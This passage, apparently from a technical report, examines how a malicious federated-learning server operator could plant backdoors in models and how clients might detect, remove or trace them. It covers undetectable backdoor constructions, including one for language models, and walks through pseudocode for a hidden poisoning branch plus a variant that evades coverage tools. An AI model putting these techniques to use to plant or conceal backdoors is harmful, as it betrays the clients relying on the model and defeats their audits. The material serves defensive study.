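The trainer draws the g and b values at random and leaves them fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights w. To plant a backdoor, the attacker draws the g values from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the key to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Turning an angle from 36° to 216° has the same effect on its cosine, changing it from 0.81 to −0.81.

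The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the resulting regularity would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same problems being hard.

The construction is similar for ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting this extra variation is the sparse PCA problem, which is thought to be hard based on a conjecture that it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph.

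Both backdoors have a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and reuse it. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in the cosine construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.

#### Extensions to other networks

Kalavasis and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any neural network, provided that even an honest developer would obfuscate the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. They argue that companies have good reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets, and they extend the attack to language models by hiding signals in ordinary-looking text. But the form of obfuscation they need is far too inefficient for practical use. A hospital would also have reason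 to question the administrator if the global model arrived obfuscated without prior agreement.

Choudhary and colleagues came closer to real systems. They added random noise to selected weights of a trained image classifier and hid a sparse signal in it. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time in a vision transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. In a ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 8.5 points, which a client would probably notice.

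For one type of backdoor, a proof shows that nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a noisy model. Their own attack avoids the noise. They conjecture, but don't prove, that it is undetectable, and the conjecture covers only auditors who have no clean model for comparison.

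Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. It lets the key holder change an input considerably while the model's output stays almost the same. This could help someone disguise one thing as another, but it doesn't let them choose any label they like.

### What the theorems mean for a federated model

The theorems rule out an inspection method that works for every model, but they don't show that a typical backdoor would go undetected or that a planted path like the one in DABS would be hard to find. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's detectors would find such a path.

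The proofs apply most directly when the operator tampers before training starts. Suppose a federation trained a cosine network, with the server choosing the random layer and the clients training only the output weights. The operator could plant Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor in that layer, and honest training would leave it intact. Saved versions of the model wouldn't help the clients detect the backdoor, because every version would contain the same layer. The clients could prevent the attack by generating the random numbers jointly, with a protocol that stops any one party from choosing the result.

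Most federated models are deep networks in which the clients train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive this kind of training. They show how to rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it, but an operator could hardly use this method during federated training, because every client would find that its training had no effect. The method would be more useful for a model at release.

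A client with saved versions of the model also has evidence that the theorems don't cover. If the operator used Choudhary and colleagues' attack between rounds, the client couldn't tell whether the new noise contained a backdoor, but it could see that somebody had added noise. Honest averaging wouldn't add noise unless the system did so deliberately for privacy. An unexplained edit might be reason enough for a consortium to stop using the model, though phone owners would rarely have this clue.

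Backdoors that come only from mislabelled training data have weaker theoretical guarantees of staying hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if such training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn that rule too. The result would apply to a fake client that only poisons its data, but not to an operator who writes the weights or picks the random numbers. To use it, a hospital would need examples of triggered inputs, which it is unlikely to have before an attack is discovered.

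### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

A program that adds numbers correctly except on some unknown inputs illustrates the idea. To compute 30 + 45 without trusting the program on that sum, you pick a random number, say 12, and have the program compute 30 + 12 and 45 − 12. You then have it add the results, 42 and 33, to get 75. If the program fails on a random 15% of inputs, all three calls succeed about 61% of the time, so repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 30 + 45 gains almost nothing, because you rarely give the program that sum directly.

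The same approach provably works for machine-learning models if the true answers have a suitable structure. One version produces a whole clean model when the correct labels nearly follow a simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree. Another corrects individual predictions when the true relationship is close to linear or polynomial. Neither needs the weights, so a hospital could apply them to its own copy of the model. But nobody has shown that recognising tumours or birds has this structure. A fraud model based on a few yes-or-no indicators might be a better candidate.

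Removing a backdoor is much less reliable for the deep networks that people use in practice. Choudhary and colleagues continued training their backdoored models on 1% of the original data. In one case, this reduced the attack success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two of the CIFAR-10 models still had success rates of at least 99%.

TrojAI scored removal methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success they eliminated by the share of ordinary performance they kept. A method that eliminated 60% of the attack's success and kept 90% of ordinary performance would score 0.54. The best score for language models on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52, and they describe complete removal as unsolved. A hospital can still try pruning or retraining its own copy, but it shouldn't assume that doing so has removed the backdoor.

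### Tracing a backdoor to the server

A client that scans the model and finds a backdoor gets a trigger or a suspicious set of weights, which does not identify who planted the backdoor. A malicious client can scale up its update to push the global model to almost the same values that the server operator could write directly. There seems to be no tested method for determining from the weights alone whether a client or the operator was responsible.

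Weights that are exactly zero might expose tampering by the server operator. Other clients' updates always change the average slightly, so a malicious client would find it hard to make hundreds of weights exactly zero. If a hospital found a planted path surrounded by exact zeros, somebody probably edited the model after averaging. Finding no exact zeros would not rule out such an edit, because an operator could add a little noise to the weights.

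The time and place at which the backdoor appears are more useful clues:

- If it is in the model that clients receive before the first round, no client's update can have caused it. The operator may still be innocent, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the poison came from an outside language model.
- If only one hospital's copy contains it, something went wrong after aggregation.
- If the released file contains it but the last training model doesn't, suspicion falls on whoever handled the release.
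- If it appears between two ordinary rounds, either a client or the operator could be responsible.

To resolve the last case, investigators would need the individual updates from that round, with digital signatures to show that the clients sent them. They could then repeat the averaging. If the result didn't match the model the server sent out, the server altered the model. If it did match, they could look for the update that introduced the backdoor, but the server's operator might have invented the client that signed it.

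## What white-box testing of the server's code could and could not expose

White-box testing can reveal tampering written into the server's program, but not an administrator who edits the model file without changing the program. Even a thorough test means little if the server later runs a different version of the code.

### The tools of white-box testing

White-box testing means using the source code to design tests. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* describes it as testing the "internal structures or workings of an application" as opposed to its functionality. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which an international board uses to certify software testers, contrasts it with black-box testing, where testers work from the specification alone. A black-box tester of a federated learning server would send updates and check the model it returns. A white-box tester would also read the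 aggregation code and choose inputs that make particular lines run.

The simplest tool is the unit test, which runs one small part of the program on its own and compares the result with a known answer. To test the aggregation routine, a tester could give it the updates and scan counts from the earlier hospital example and check that it returns 0.60. Developers usually write the unit tests for their own code, so a developer who planted malicious code would probably also have written the tests for it.

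Coverage tools record which parts of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage counts the paths out of each decision, so an "if" needs one test in which its condition is true and another in which it is false. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but not the other way round.

Static analysis examines the code without running it. For example, a tool could list every statement that can change the global model's weights and trace where the new values come from. In an honest server, those values should come from the previous model, the clients' updates and a few documented settings. Such analysis is harder in a language like Python, where a program can load or rewrite parts of itself while it runs.

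In a code review, people read the code and question whatever they can't explain. ISTQB calls the most formal type of review an inspection, which the code's author may not lead. ISTQB also recommends reviewing small amounts at a time so that reviewers don't lose concentration.

Testers can also compare the program with a reference implementation that somebody else has written from the specification. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers find bugs by running the same operation in different machine-learning frameworks, or on different types of processor, and comparing the results. This works only for operations that have more than one implementation, and it can produce false alarms. Federated averaging is easy to check this way because the whole rule is a weighted average, which a tester could rewrite in a few lines. The comparison must still allow for small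 differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change how the computer rounds them.

### Testing for mistakes and searching for sabotage

These tools are mainly for finding mistakes. ISTQB traces defects to human error, caused by things such as time pressure, complexity and tiredness. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, a saboteur wants to hide the defect, and can read the tests first and write code that passes them.

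Research on federated learning software has also concentrated on mistakes. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) classified 1,119 bugs from 17 frameworks, about two-thirds of them from one framework, FATE. The most common symptoms were wrong results (544 bugs) and crashes (341). Only 19 bugs involved model aggregation. Wrong or missing conditions caused another 124, which branch testing is well suited to finding.

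In *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning*, Saed, Alam and Roy (2026) studied 495 questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and 9,116 bug reports and code changes from 92 projects. Developers had persistent trouble with installation, incompatible versions, unstable training and incorrect performance measurements. Neither study could reveal much about sabotage, because hidden tampering would be in the data only if somebody had noticed it and reported it as a bug.

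#### Debugging tools that trust the server

The most relevant debugging tool looks for faulty clients. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, give the example of a developer who trains a model on chest X-rays from several hospitals and sees that some of them are reporting unusually high errors. FedDebug then helps the developer find the cause:

1. During training, it records each client's model and performance figures.
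2. The developer replays the recorded rounds in a simulation, while the real training continues, and finds the round where the trouble began.
3. FedDebug feeds randomly generated images to all the clients' models from that round and compares which neurons activate. It flags the client whose model behaves most differently.
4. The developer removes that client, retrains from the bad round onwards and replaces the live global model with the repaired one.

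Across 68 set-ups, FedDebug always found the faulty client when there was only one, and it was 90.3% accurate when there were several. Recording the data made a round only 1.2% longer. But Gill and colleagues define the developer as the person who "writes, deploys, and monitors" the application at the central server, so the tool's user is the person a test for a malicious server would have to investigate. If that person poisoned the global model, FedDebug would probably find nothing unusual, because, like CrowdGuard, it only compares the clients with each other.

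A malicious operator could use the repair function to remove an honest hospital and replace the global model. A tester reading the code would find only a documented feature working as intended. FedDebug's recordings would help an outside investigator if the system copied them somewhere the operator couldn't edit them. But with secure aggregation, the server wouldn't have the individual models to record.

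#### Checking the averaging rule

*Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (Dadras and Yurtsever, 2026) comes closer to testing the server itself. It presents FedBrew, a research simulator with checks for experiments that run without errors but don't follow the intended procedure. One check gives the aggregation routine a fixed set of client models and compares the result with an independently calculated weighted average. Others verify that no training example belongs to two clients, or that an interrupted run resumes correctly.

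They also test some of the checks by introducing faults, such as a misspelt setting or a client model containing invalid numbers. FedBrew rejects both. These are good tests for errors that researchers make by accident, but the checks would not catch a backdoor, which would contain valid numbers. The comparison with the reference average runs when developers change the code, but not necessarily in every round of training.

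A tester can recognise a wrong average more easily than many other faults, because federated averaging has an exact formula that gives the right answer for any set of updates. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs without obvious symptoms into nine categories and finds that eight have no general rule for telling a correct result from an incorrect one.

#### Tools that look for planted code

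Some researchers search for deliberate backdoors in software, usually by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes and memory errors. *ROSA* (2025) adapts it to finding backdoors, and *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for them whenever developers change the code or publish a new release. Lily monitors the program during fuzzing and connects suspicious behaviour to recent changes. Even when two releases differed by thousands or millions of lines, it left fewer than a dozen for a person to read.

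These results suggest that automated tools can find planted code in large programs. But Lily targets hidden functions that give someone extra privileges or unauthorised features. A line of code that changes a model's weights doesn't give anyone a password or greater access, so Lily's monitor might not flag it as a backdoor.

No published study seems to test a federated learning server's code for deliberate poisoning. Wang and Li consider a malicious server, but their detector runs on the client and examines the model it receives. Other audits trust the server. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), for instance, checks whether clients have tampered with their models and puts a malicious or compromised server "out of scope". A useful experiment would plant poisoning code in copies of an open-source framework and measure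 how much of it independent testers found. Until somebody does this, the case for white-box testing against a malicious operator depends on reasoning from examples.

### A branch that runs in only one round

Suppose a federation plans to train for 3,000 rounds, and somebody has added two lines to the server's aggregation routine:

```
1  function aggregate(updates, sizes, model, round):
2      total = sum(sizes)
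3      change = 0
4      for each client k:
5          change = change + (sizes[k] / total) * updates[k]
6      new_model = model + change
7      if round == 2900:
8          new_model = new_model + load("calibration.bin")
9      return new_model
```

Lines 2 to 6 calculate the correct weighted average. In round 2,900, line 8 also adds a set of numbers from a file with a harmless-sounding name. Those numbers could be the weights of a backdoored model minus the weights of the honest one.

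The unit test with the three hospitals passes because it calls the routine with round 1 and gets 0.60. A trial run of 20 rounds and a comparison with a reference implementation over the same rounds also pass, because neither reaches round 2,900.

The coverage report would give the tester a clue by marking line 8 as code that no test has run. The tests have run seven of the routine's eight executable statements, or 87.5%. They have also covered three of the four decision outcomes, because the loop has both continued and ended but the condition on line 7 has never been true.

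A reviewer could follow this up in four steps:

1. Look for round 2,900 and the calibration file in the specification. An honest averaging rule has no reason to treat one round differently.
2. Check the repository's history to see who added the lines, what reason they gave and who approved the change.
3. Run the hospital test again with the round number set to 2,900. If the file contains +0.30 for this weight, the routine returns 0.90 instead of 0.60. If the tester's copy of the program doesn't include the file, the routine will probably crash, which is also worth investigating.
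4. Get the file from the server and test the global model with and without its contents.

A step that changes the weights after averaging could be innocent, since some systems refine the global model on the server at that stage, as in Li, Wu and Wang's experiments. The code alone doesn't reveal anybody's motive, but if the clients were promised a plain average, an undocumented step of this kind breaks that promise.

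A real coverage report would be much harder to read. If a server program has 40,000 statements and the tests run 85% of them, 6,000 don't run, and most of those will handle rare errors or belong to unused features. The tester could narrow the search with static analysis that finds which unexecuted lines can change the model. In the earlier example, this would identify line 8.

#### The same attack with full coverage

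A more careful saboteur could avoid the coverage report by replacing lines 7 and 8 with a single line:

```
7      new_model = new_model + (round == 2900) * offset
```

In many programming languages, a comparison counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. This line therefore runs in every round but adds zero in all of them except round 2,900. A single test in round 1 now achieves 100% statement and branch coverage, and the result is still 0.60. ISTQB warns about defects that appear only with particular data, such as a division that fails only when the denominator is zero.

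Someone reading the code would still have a good chance of noticing the strange line. An automated test could also find it by repeating the hospital calculation for every round number from 1 to 3,000 and checking that the answer never changes, which would take very little time. The test works because the averaging rule doesn't depend on the round number, but somebody has to think of varying that number.

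### Clean code and an altered model file

Now suppose nobody has tampered with the code. The aggregation routine contains only the honest average, and the server uses it like this in each round:

```
1  model = load("global_model.bin")
2  updates, sizes = train_on_clients(model)
3  model = aggregate(updates, sizes, model)
4  save(model, "global_model.bin")
```

At the end of round 2,900, line 4 saves the correct model. The administrator replaces the file with a backdoored version, and line 1 loads it at the start of round 2,901. The clients then receive the backdoored weights and continue training from them.

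If an administrator changes a data file while the aggregation routine isn't running, every white-box test of the server's code can still pass. The tests run every line, the averages match the reference implementation, and static analysis finds no route for unexplained numbers to enter the calculation. The reviewers are right to approve the code, because it does what it should.

Some servers keep the model in memory between rounds instead of reloading it, but they usually save copies to recover from a crash. An administrator could alter a copy and restart the server to load it. FedBrew's recovery checks reject an incomplete saved state, but an altered model can be complete. At the end of training, altering the saved file may be enough without a restart, because that file may be what users receive.

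A reviewer might object that line 1 uses whatever is in the file without checking it. This is a missing safeguard rather than a faulty line, and ISTQB notes that white-box testing may not detect requirements that the code fails to implement. The server could record a hash of the model when it saves the file and check the hash when it loads the file. That would catch accidental damage, but an administrator with root access could replace both the model and the hash. Even if the hash were stored where the administrator couldn't change it, the administrator could modify the program that calculates it.

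To expose the change, someone would have to recompute the average from the clients' real updates, which checks the server's output rather than its code.

### Five premises

The argument that white-box testing would reveal a malicious operator needs five things to be true:

1. The tampering is in the code.
2. The tester sees all the code, including libraries and configuration.
3. The tests reach the tampering and recognise it as wrong.
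4. The tested code is the code that ran.
5. The tester is independent of the operator.

If all five hold, a clean result is good evidence that the server is honest, but not proof, because testing cannot show that defects are absent. If any of them fails, the tester may approve a server that is poisoning the model. A suspicious finding is more robust, because an unexplained line of code that alters the weights needs explaining even if the tester saw only part of the system.

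#### The tampering is in the code

At each of the six points where an operator can interfere, there is a way to do it without changing the server's program.

| Point of tampering | What a tester might find in the code | How to do it without changing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A step that mislabels pre-training data | Replace the starting model file |
| Choice of clients | A rule that favours certain clients | Block some clients' connections |
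| Fake clients | A routine that generates participants | Register them from outside, like real clients |
| Aggregation | An extra branch or the wrong weights | Overwrite the saved model |
| Different models for different clients | A rule that picks a model by client | Swap the model on its way out of the server |
| Final model | An export step that alters the weights | Replace the released file |

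The methods in the right-hand column are often easier for someone with root access because they bypass code review, whereas a malicious change to the repository is recorded under a name. The left-hand methods make more sense for a developer who can change the code but has no access to the server. White-box testing is therefore better suited to catching a dishonest developer than a dishonest administrator.

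The server's code may limit what an administrator can do. If the server checks its inputs, restricts who can replace files and sends its logs elsewhere, tampering from outside the program becomes harder to hide. White-box tests can confirm that these protections work as written, as long as the administrator hasn't disabled them.

#### The tester sees all the code

Many organisations don't publish their server code. Shao and colleagues had to exclude IBM's framework from their study because its public repository contained an installable package but no source code. A client could have run that package and observed what it did, but could not have tested the code line by line.

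Kairouz and colleagues ask how anyone can test federated learning software for correctness if organisations "may opt not to open-source code", and they suggest exploring black-box testing. Their question is about differential privacy, in which the server limits the size of each update and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. This part of their paper assumes a trusted server, so they are asking how to find mistakes in an honest organisation's privacy protections. Testing is harder if the organisation might be dishonest.

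Black-box testing could find the branch for round 2,900, because a tester could try all 3,000 round numbers. If the branch instead ran only when a client with a particular 20-digit identifier took part, random testing would almost certainly miss it, because there are 10^20 possible identifiers. A tester with the source code would see the comparison, even without knowing whose identifier it was. This is the strongest reason for clients to insist on seeing the code.

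A consortium could make access to the code a condition of joining, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. It would need access to the server's third-party libraries as well as the aggregation routine. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* that developers often trust popular machine-learning libraries without reviewing them carefully, which lets attackers slip malicious code into training. The consortium would also need the scripts that start the server, back up its files and convert the final model for release, because these can change the model too.

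Configuration files matter as well. Developers fixed 11% of the bugs in Shao and colleagues' collection by changing the configuration instead of the program. A malicious operator could edit the same files to raise the server learning rate or load a different starting model. FedBrew won't run with a setting it doesn't recognise. This catches misspelled settings, but it wouldn't stop an operator from giving a valid setting a harmful value.

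A tester who read only the main program would also miss malicious code in a plug-in. FedBrew, for example, lets researchers add a new aggregation method as a plug-in without modifying the main program. It records a hash of each plug-in it loads, so a tester could at least tell that the plug-in existed and ask for a copy.

#### The tests reach the tampering and recognise it

Tests usually run in a simplified environment with a few clients, small models and a short training run. Sabotage can depend on anything that differs in the real system, such as the date, the machine's name or the number of clients. A test with a few clients could try every training round number and still miss sabotage that also requires at least 1,000 connected clients. Malicious code could also check for signs of a test and behave normally if it finds them.

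Testers can respond by making the test environment as realistic as possible and by searching the code for conditions that have nothing to do with averaging. Searching the code is probably more reliable, because a legitimate aggregation routine has little need to check the date or the machine's name, and the tester doesn't have to guess which value triggers the attack. But malicious code could be far from the aggregation routine, or spread over several changes that each look harmless.

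A test can run the tampered code and still miss the tampering if it checks the wrong thing. For example, a developer could write a test that runs line 8 but checks only that the model still has the right number of weights. The coverage report would show 100%, and the test would pass with the backdoor in place. Testers should read the existing tests as well as the code, and write their own tests for the rules the clients care about.

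Those rules have to be precise. Dadras and Yurtsever point out that automated checks can't determine which conditions the researcher should have specified. Their example is a server that weights clients by the number of examples they processed in the latest update instead of by the full size of their training data. Either weighting produces a plausible model.

The choice could matter to the three hospitals. Suppose each processes at most 200 scans per round, so they use 100, 200 and 200. The server would then weight them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new value would be 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.56 instead of 0.60, and the third hospital's share of the average would fall from 60% to 40%. If the agreement said only that larger hospitals count for more, a tester couldn't say that the server had broken it. An operator could exploit that ambiguity to reduce one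 member's influence.

Robust aggregation is harder to test than plain averaging because an operator can use a correctly written filter as an excuse to exclude an honest hospital. Testers would need to run realistic updates from every member through the filter and see which members lose influence over the global model.

#### The tested code is the code that ran

A tester normally works on a copy of the code. The administrator can show the tester a clean copy while running a modified one, or change the server after the test. The test also provides no assurance about later updates.

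Ordinary records help with honest mistakes. FedBrew saves each experiment's settings, whether tracked files had uncommitted changes and, when available, the identifier of the code version in the repository. But Dadras and Yurtsever acknowledge that the identifier doesn't show what was in the modified files and doesn't cover untracked files. An administrator with root access could also edit the record. Stronger evidence would require both remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which program is running, and a build process that outsiders can reproduce.

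Some experimental systems have no final version of the server's code to test in advance. *FedReason* (2026) uses a large language model to write the aggregation program and revise it during training. In 20 main runs, the system accepted 120 programs. When some clients were malicious, the programs excluded clients in 225 of 240 rounds. In another experiment, the language model detected at round 11 that its own rule had mistakenly reduced three clients' weights to about 0.02, and it replaced the rule.

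A tester could check the software that runs these programs and the limits on what they can do, but not an aggregation rule that doesn't exist yet. Mistaken exclusions would also be difficult to tell from malicious ones. An administrator could change the language model's instructions so that it wrote a program that disadvantaged one hospital, and the result might look much like an accidental exclusion. The clients would need a saved copy of every program and a record of the round in which the server used it.

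#### The tester is independent of the operator

ISTQB describes four levels of independence, in which the tester is the code's author, a colleague on the same team, someone from another team in the organisation, or someone from outside it. It recommends combining several levels, because developers know their own code well while outsiders notice different problems. Its main argument for independence is that people have different blind spots, and it doesn't discuss testers who are dishonest or under pressure.

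Even an outside tester may not be independent enough if the operator is malicious. An operator who supplies the code, chooses the test cases and provides the computer can influence the result without the tester's knowledge. With root access to the test machine, the operator could alter the testing tools or replace a failed result with a pass. A tester should instead get the code directly from the repository, run it on a separate machine and report to the clients.

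Independent review of the server's code is realistic for a small consortium. If one of five banks runs the server, the other four could appoint their own reviewers and agree that no change goes live without their approval. Engineers from a rival bank would have a strong incentive to look for code that favours the bank in charge. Phone owners whose devices help train a company's model would have to rely on an auditor the company allows in, or on outside researchers if the company publishes its code.

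## Proving that the tested code is the code that ran

A tester's approval of the server's source code doesn't show which program the administrator later starts. Clients can verify this through four links connecting the reviewed source to the running server.

### From source code to a running server

1. **Reproducible build.** Software usually has to be built into an executable file, or binary, before a computer runs it. If the build is reproducible, anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same binary, and so the same hash. That hash serves as the program's fingerprint.
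2. **Transparency log.** The developer publishes the fingerprint in a public, append-only log. Anyone can read the log, and outsiders can detect any attempt to delete or rewrite an entry.
3. **Trusted execution environment.** The server runs the binary in a protected area of the processor, which encrypts its memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one.
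4. **Remote attestation.** The hardware measures what it has loaded and signs the resulting fingerprint with a key tied to the chip. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the fingerprint in the log. It sends its update only if both checks succeed.

On a virtual machine, the hardware measures only the first piece of software to load, and each layer then measures the next. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google does this, starting from firmware small enough for one expert to review in full.

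Suppose reviewers approve a version of the server, and the administrator then adds a branch that poisons the model in round 2,900. The new binary will have a different fingerprint from the approved one, so the clients won't send their updates. If any link in the chain is missing, the administrator can get around this check.

| Missing link | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Publish clean source code but build the binary from a modified copy |
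| Transparency log | Get a special version accepted by one client without outsiders finding out |
| Trusted execution environment | Start the approved binary, then change the model in its memory |
| Remote attestation | Run a different binary and claim that it is the approved one |

A company can still publish a malicious version, but the log prevents it from doing so secretly. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Google's phones reject server software that isn't in the log, so the company can't give one phone a special version without leaving a public trace. Somebody still has to read the log and examine the code behind each entry.

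*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 applications for trusted execution environments and found that 91% did not have reproducible builds. Eighty-eight applications lacked public source code, a public reference to compare the build with, or both. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 from public documentation and three more with the developers' help.

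The obstacles to reproducing a build are often mundane. A build may record the time or the name of the folder it ran in, and one different byte changes the fingerprint. A rebuild of an older version of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework matched the original only after its developers revealed the path of their build folder. Other projects rule out reproduction by design, for example by including a secret key in the binary. Only one of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed described reproducibility as a priority. A consortium can avoid much of this trouble by using tools such as Nix or Bazel from the start. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used such tools were reproducible, compared with 5.3% of those with no specified build system.

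### What attestation leaves out

Kairouz and colleagues point out that attestation shows which binary is running, not whether it behaves well. If the reviewers approved source code that already contained the branch for round 2,900, all four links would hold and the server would still poison the model. Attestation can therefore show that a code review applies to the real server, but it can't catch malicious code that the reviewers missed.

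The fingerprint also covers only the program, not the data it loads later. If an administrator replaced the saved model with a poisoned one between rounds, an attested server that reads its model from an ordinary disk would load it and still pass attestation.

The program can prevent a simple swap by sealing the file, which means encrypting and authenticating it with a key that never leaves the protected area. But the administrator could still restore an old sealed file (a rollback) or start two copies of the server from the same file (a fork). A rollback could bring back a backdoor that a malicious client had planted and later training had erased.

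### Clients that audit the server

In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) use the clients to prevent rollbacks and forks. They aim to protect the clients' data with differential privacy, which hides individual contributions behind random noise. In the training method they use, the noise in each round depends partly on the noise in earlier rounds. This reduces the total noise needed but makes it dangerous to run a round twice.

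Suppose a client's contribution to one weight is 10 and the noise is 37. A malicious server runs the round with this client and several fake ones that send zeros, and gets 47. It then restores the saved state, runs the round again with only the fake clients, and gets 37. The difference, 10, is the real client's contribution.

The researchers put a small program called the planner in the protected area, using Intel SGX. It holds the seeds for the noise, enforces the rules on how often each client may take part, picks auditors and adds up the encrypted updates. The rest of the server is untrusted. Each round works like this:

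1. The server proposes the participants and starts a copy of the planner. It also supplies the evidence chain, a series of signed records from earlier rounds, each containing a hash of the one before.
2. The planner checks the chain and the participants. The latest record names the clients that must audit this round.
3. The planner sends the auditors a signed statement. Each auditor uses remote attestation to check that a genuine planner produced it and that the chain belongs to the right training run. It also checks that it has never approved a planner for this point in the chain before. If everything is in order, it signs its approval.
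4. Once enough auditors have approved, the planner issues a new record, which names the next auditors.
5. The participants check the planner's evidence and send their encrypted updates. The planner releases only the noisy sum.

If the server restores an old state, the chain ends at an old record. The auditors named in that record have already approved a planner for that point, so the honest ones refuse to approve another. Malicious auditors might approve twice, which is why the planner chooses auditors at random from a large pool and requires approval from more than half of them.

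Takagi and Hasegawa calculated that a run with 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds would need 129 auditors per round if a tenth of the clients were malicious and a tenth of those available dropped out. With that many auditors, the chance of a successful fork during the whole run and the chance that missing auditors would halt the training would each be at most one in 100 million. The number of auditors needed rises quickly if fewer clients are available.

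The system adds little communication for each client. An auditor receives 5,038 bytes and sends back 64, while a participant receives an extra 5,194 bytes and sends an extra 144. The whole run would need 1.29 million audits, or about one for every eight phones. The planner has about 700 lines of code, excluding libraries and the part that adds up the updates, so a reviewer could read all of it. Setup is harder because the basic protocol requires every client to approve the starting state.

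#### Which guarantees also protect the model

Several of these privacy guarantees also make poisoning harder. The planner computes the sum with code that the clients have verified, and it decrypts the result only after receiving authenticated data from the listed participants. An administrator therefore can't falsify the sum or drop the third hospital halfway through a round. Each round's record also contains a hash of its settings, including the current global model, so participants who check the hash should all be training the same model.

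The protection ends once the planner releases the sum, because the server updates the global model outside the protected area. Takagi and Hasegawa's proof lets the attacker choose which model the clients train in each round. The privacy guarantee still holds, since the limit on each update and the added noise work for any model, but the model is left open to poisoning. If we ignore the noise, the planner in the hospital example could release the correct change of +0.10, and the administrator could then add another 0.30 and send out 0.90 instead of 0.60 without causing any audit to fail.

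Moving the model update into the planner and recording a hash of the result would probably close this gap, but it would add code to review. It would not stop fake clients from sending poisoned updates. Takagi and Hasegawa assume that a trusted registry certifies the client list and keeps the share of malicious clients below a fixed limit, which excludes an operator who can invent unlimited clients.

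### Systems already in use

Google has put the whole chain into production. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced a version that collects statistics from phones. Google first used it in Gboard. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a later version for the Recorder app on Pixel phones. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues had reported that Google also trained Gboard's language models this way.

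In the Gboard system, each phone encrypts its training examples and attaches an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the Python training program and the fingerprints of the binaries allowed to run it. A key service, which runs in its own protected area, releases the decryption keys only to software that matches the policy. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software are in the public log. According to Eichner and colleagues, an independent non-profit runs the log.

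Outsiders can therefore inspect the code that trains the model without a participating phone. They can read the training program in the log, rebuild the binaries from open-source code, and compare fingerprints. The older Gboard system did not allow this.

But training can start without this inspection. Phones could require an independent auditor's signature as well as Google's, though Eichner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the production system did not require the auditor's.

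The system also protects the model between rounds. The training program saves its progress in files that it encrypts and signs, and the key service tracks which files the program may reuse. For example, if the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart only from the files saved after rounds 200 to 205. Google designed this rule to stop the operator from collecting several noisy versions of the same result. The signatures also prevent an administrator from substituting a poisoned model.

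So far, Google has used the system for models with up to 10 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected area. Even with the added security, an English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor, largely because the server no longer had to wait for phones to become available in each round.

Meta also uses trusted execution environments. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how phones use remote attestation to check an Intel SGX server before sending it data. It is less clear how much of Meta's code outsiders can check. Eichner and colleagues write that Papaya's federated learning system doesn't offer external verifiability, while Takagi and Hasegawa write that it records approved fingerprints in a verifiable log. Both descriptions could be accurate if outsiders can see the fingerprints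 but can't trace them to source code.

### Inputs and models outside the protected area

An operator could still poison a Gboard model without changing the attested program, because the program can load unpublished data that the operator supplies. Eichner and colleagues' design allows this data to include the model's starting weights. An auditor can confirm the privacy guarantee by reading how the program uses the weights, but cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights that way.

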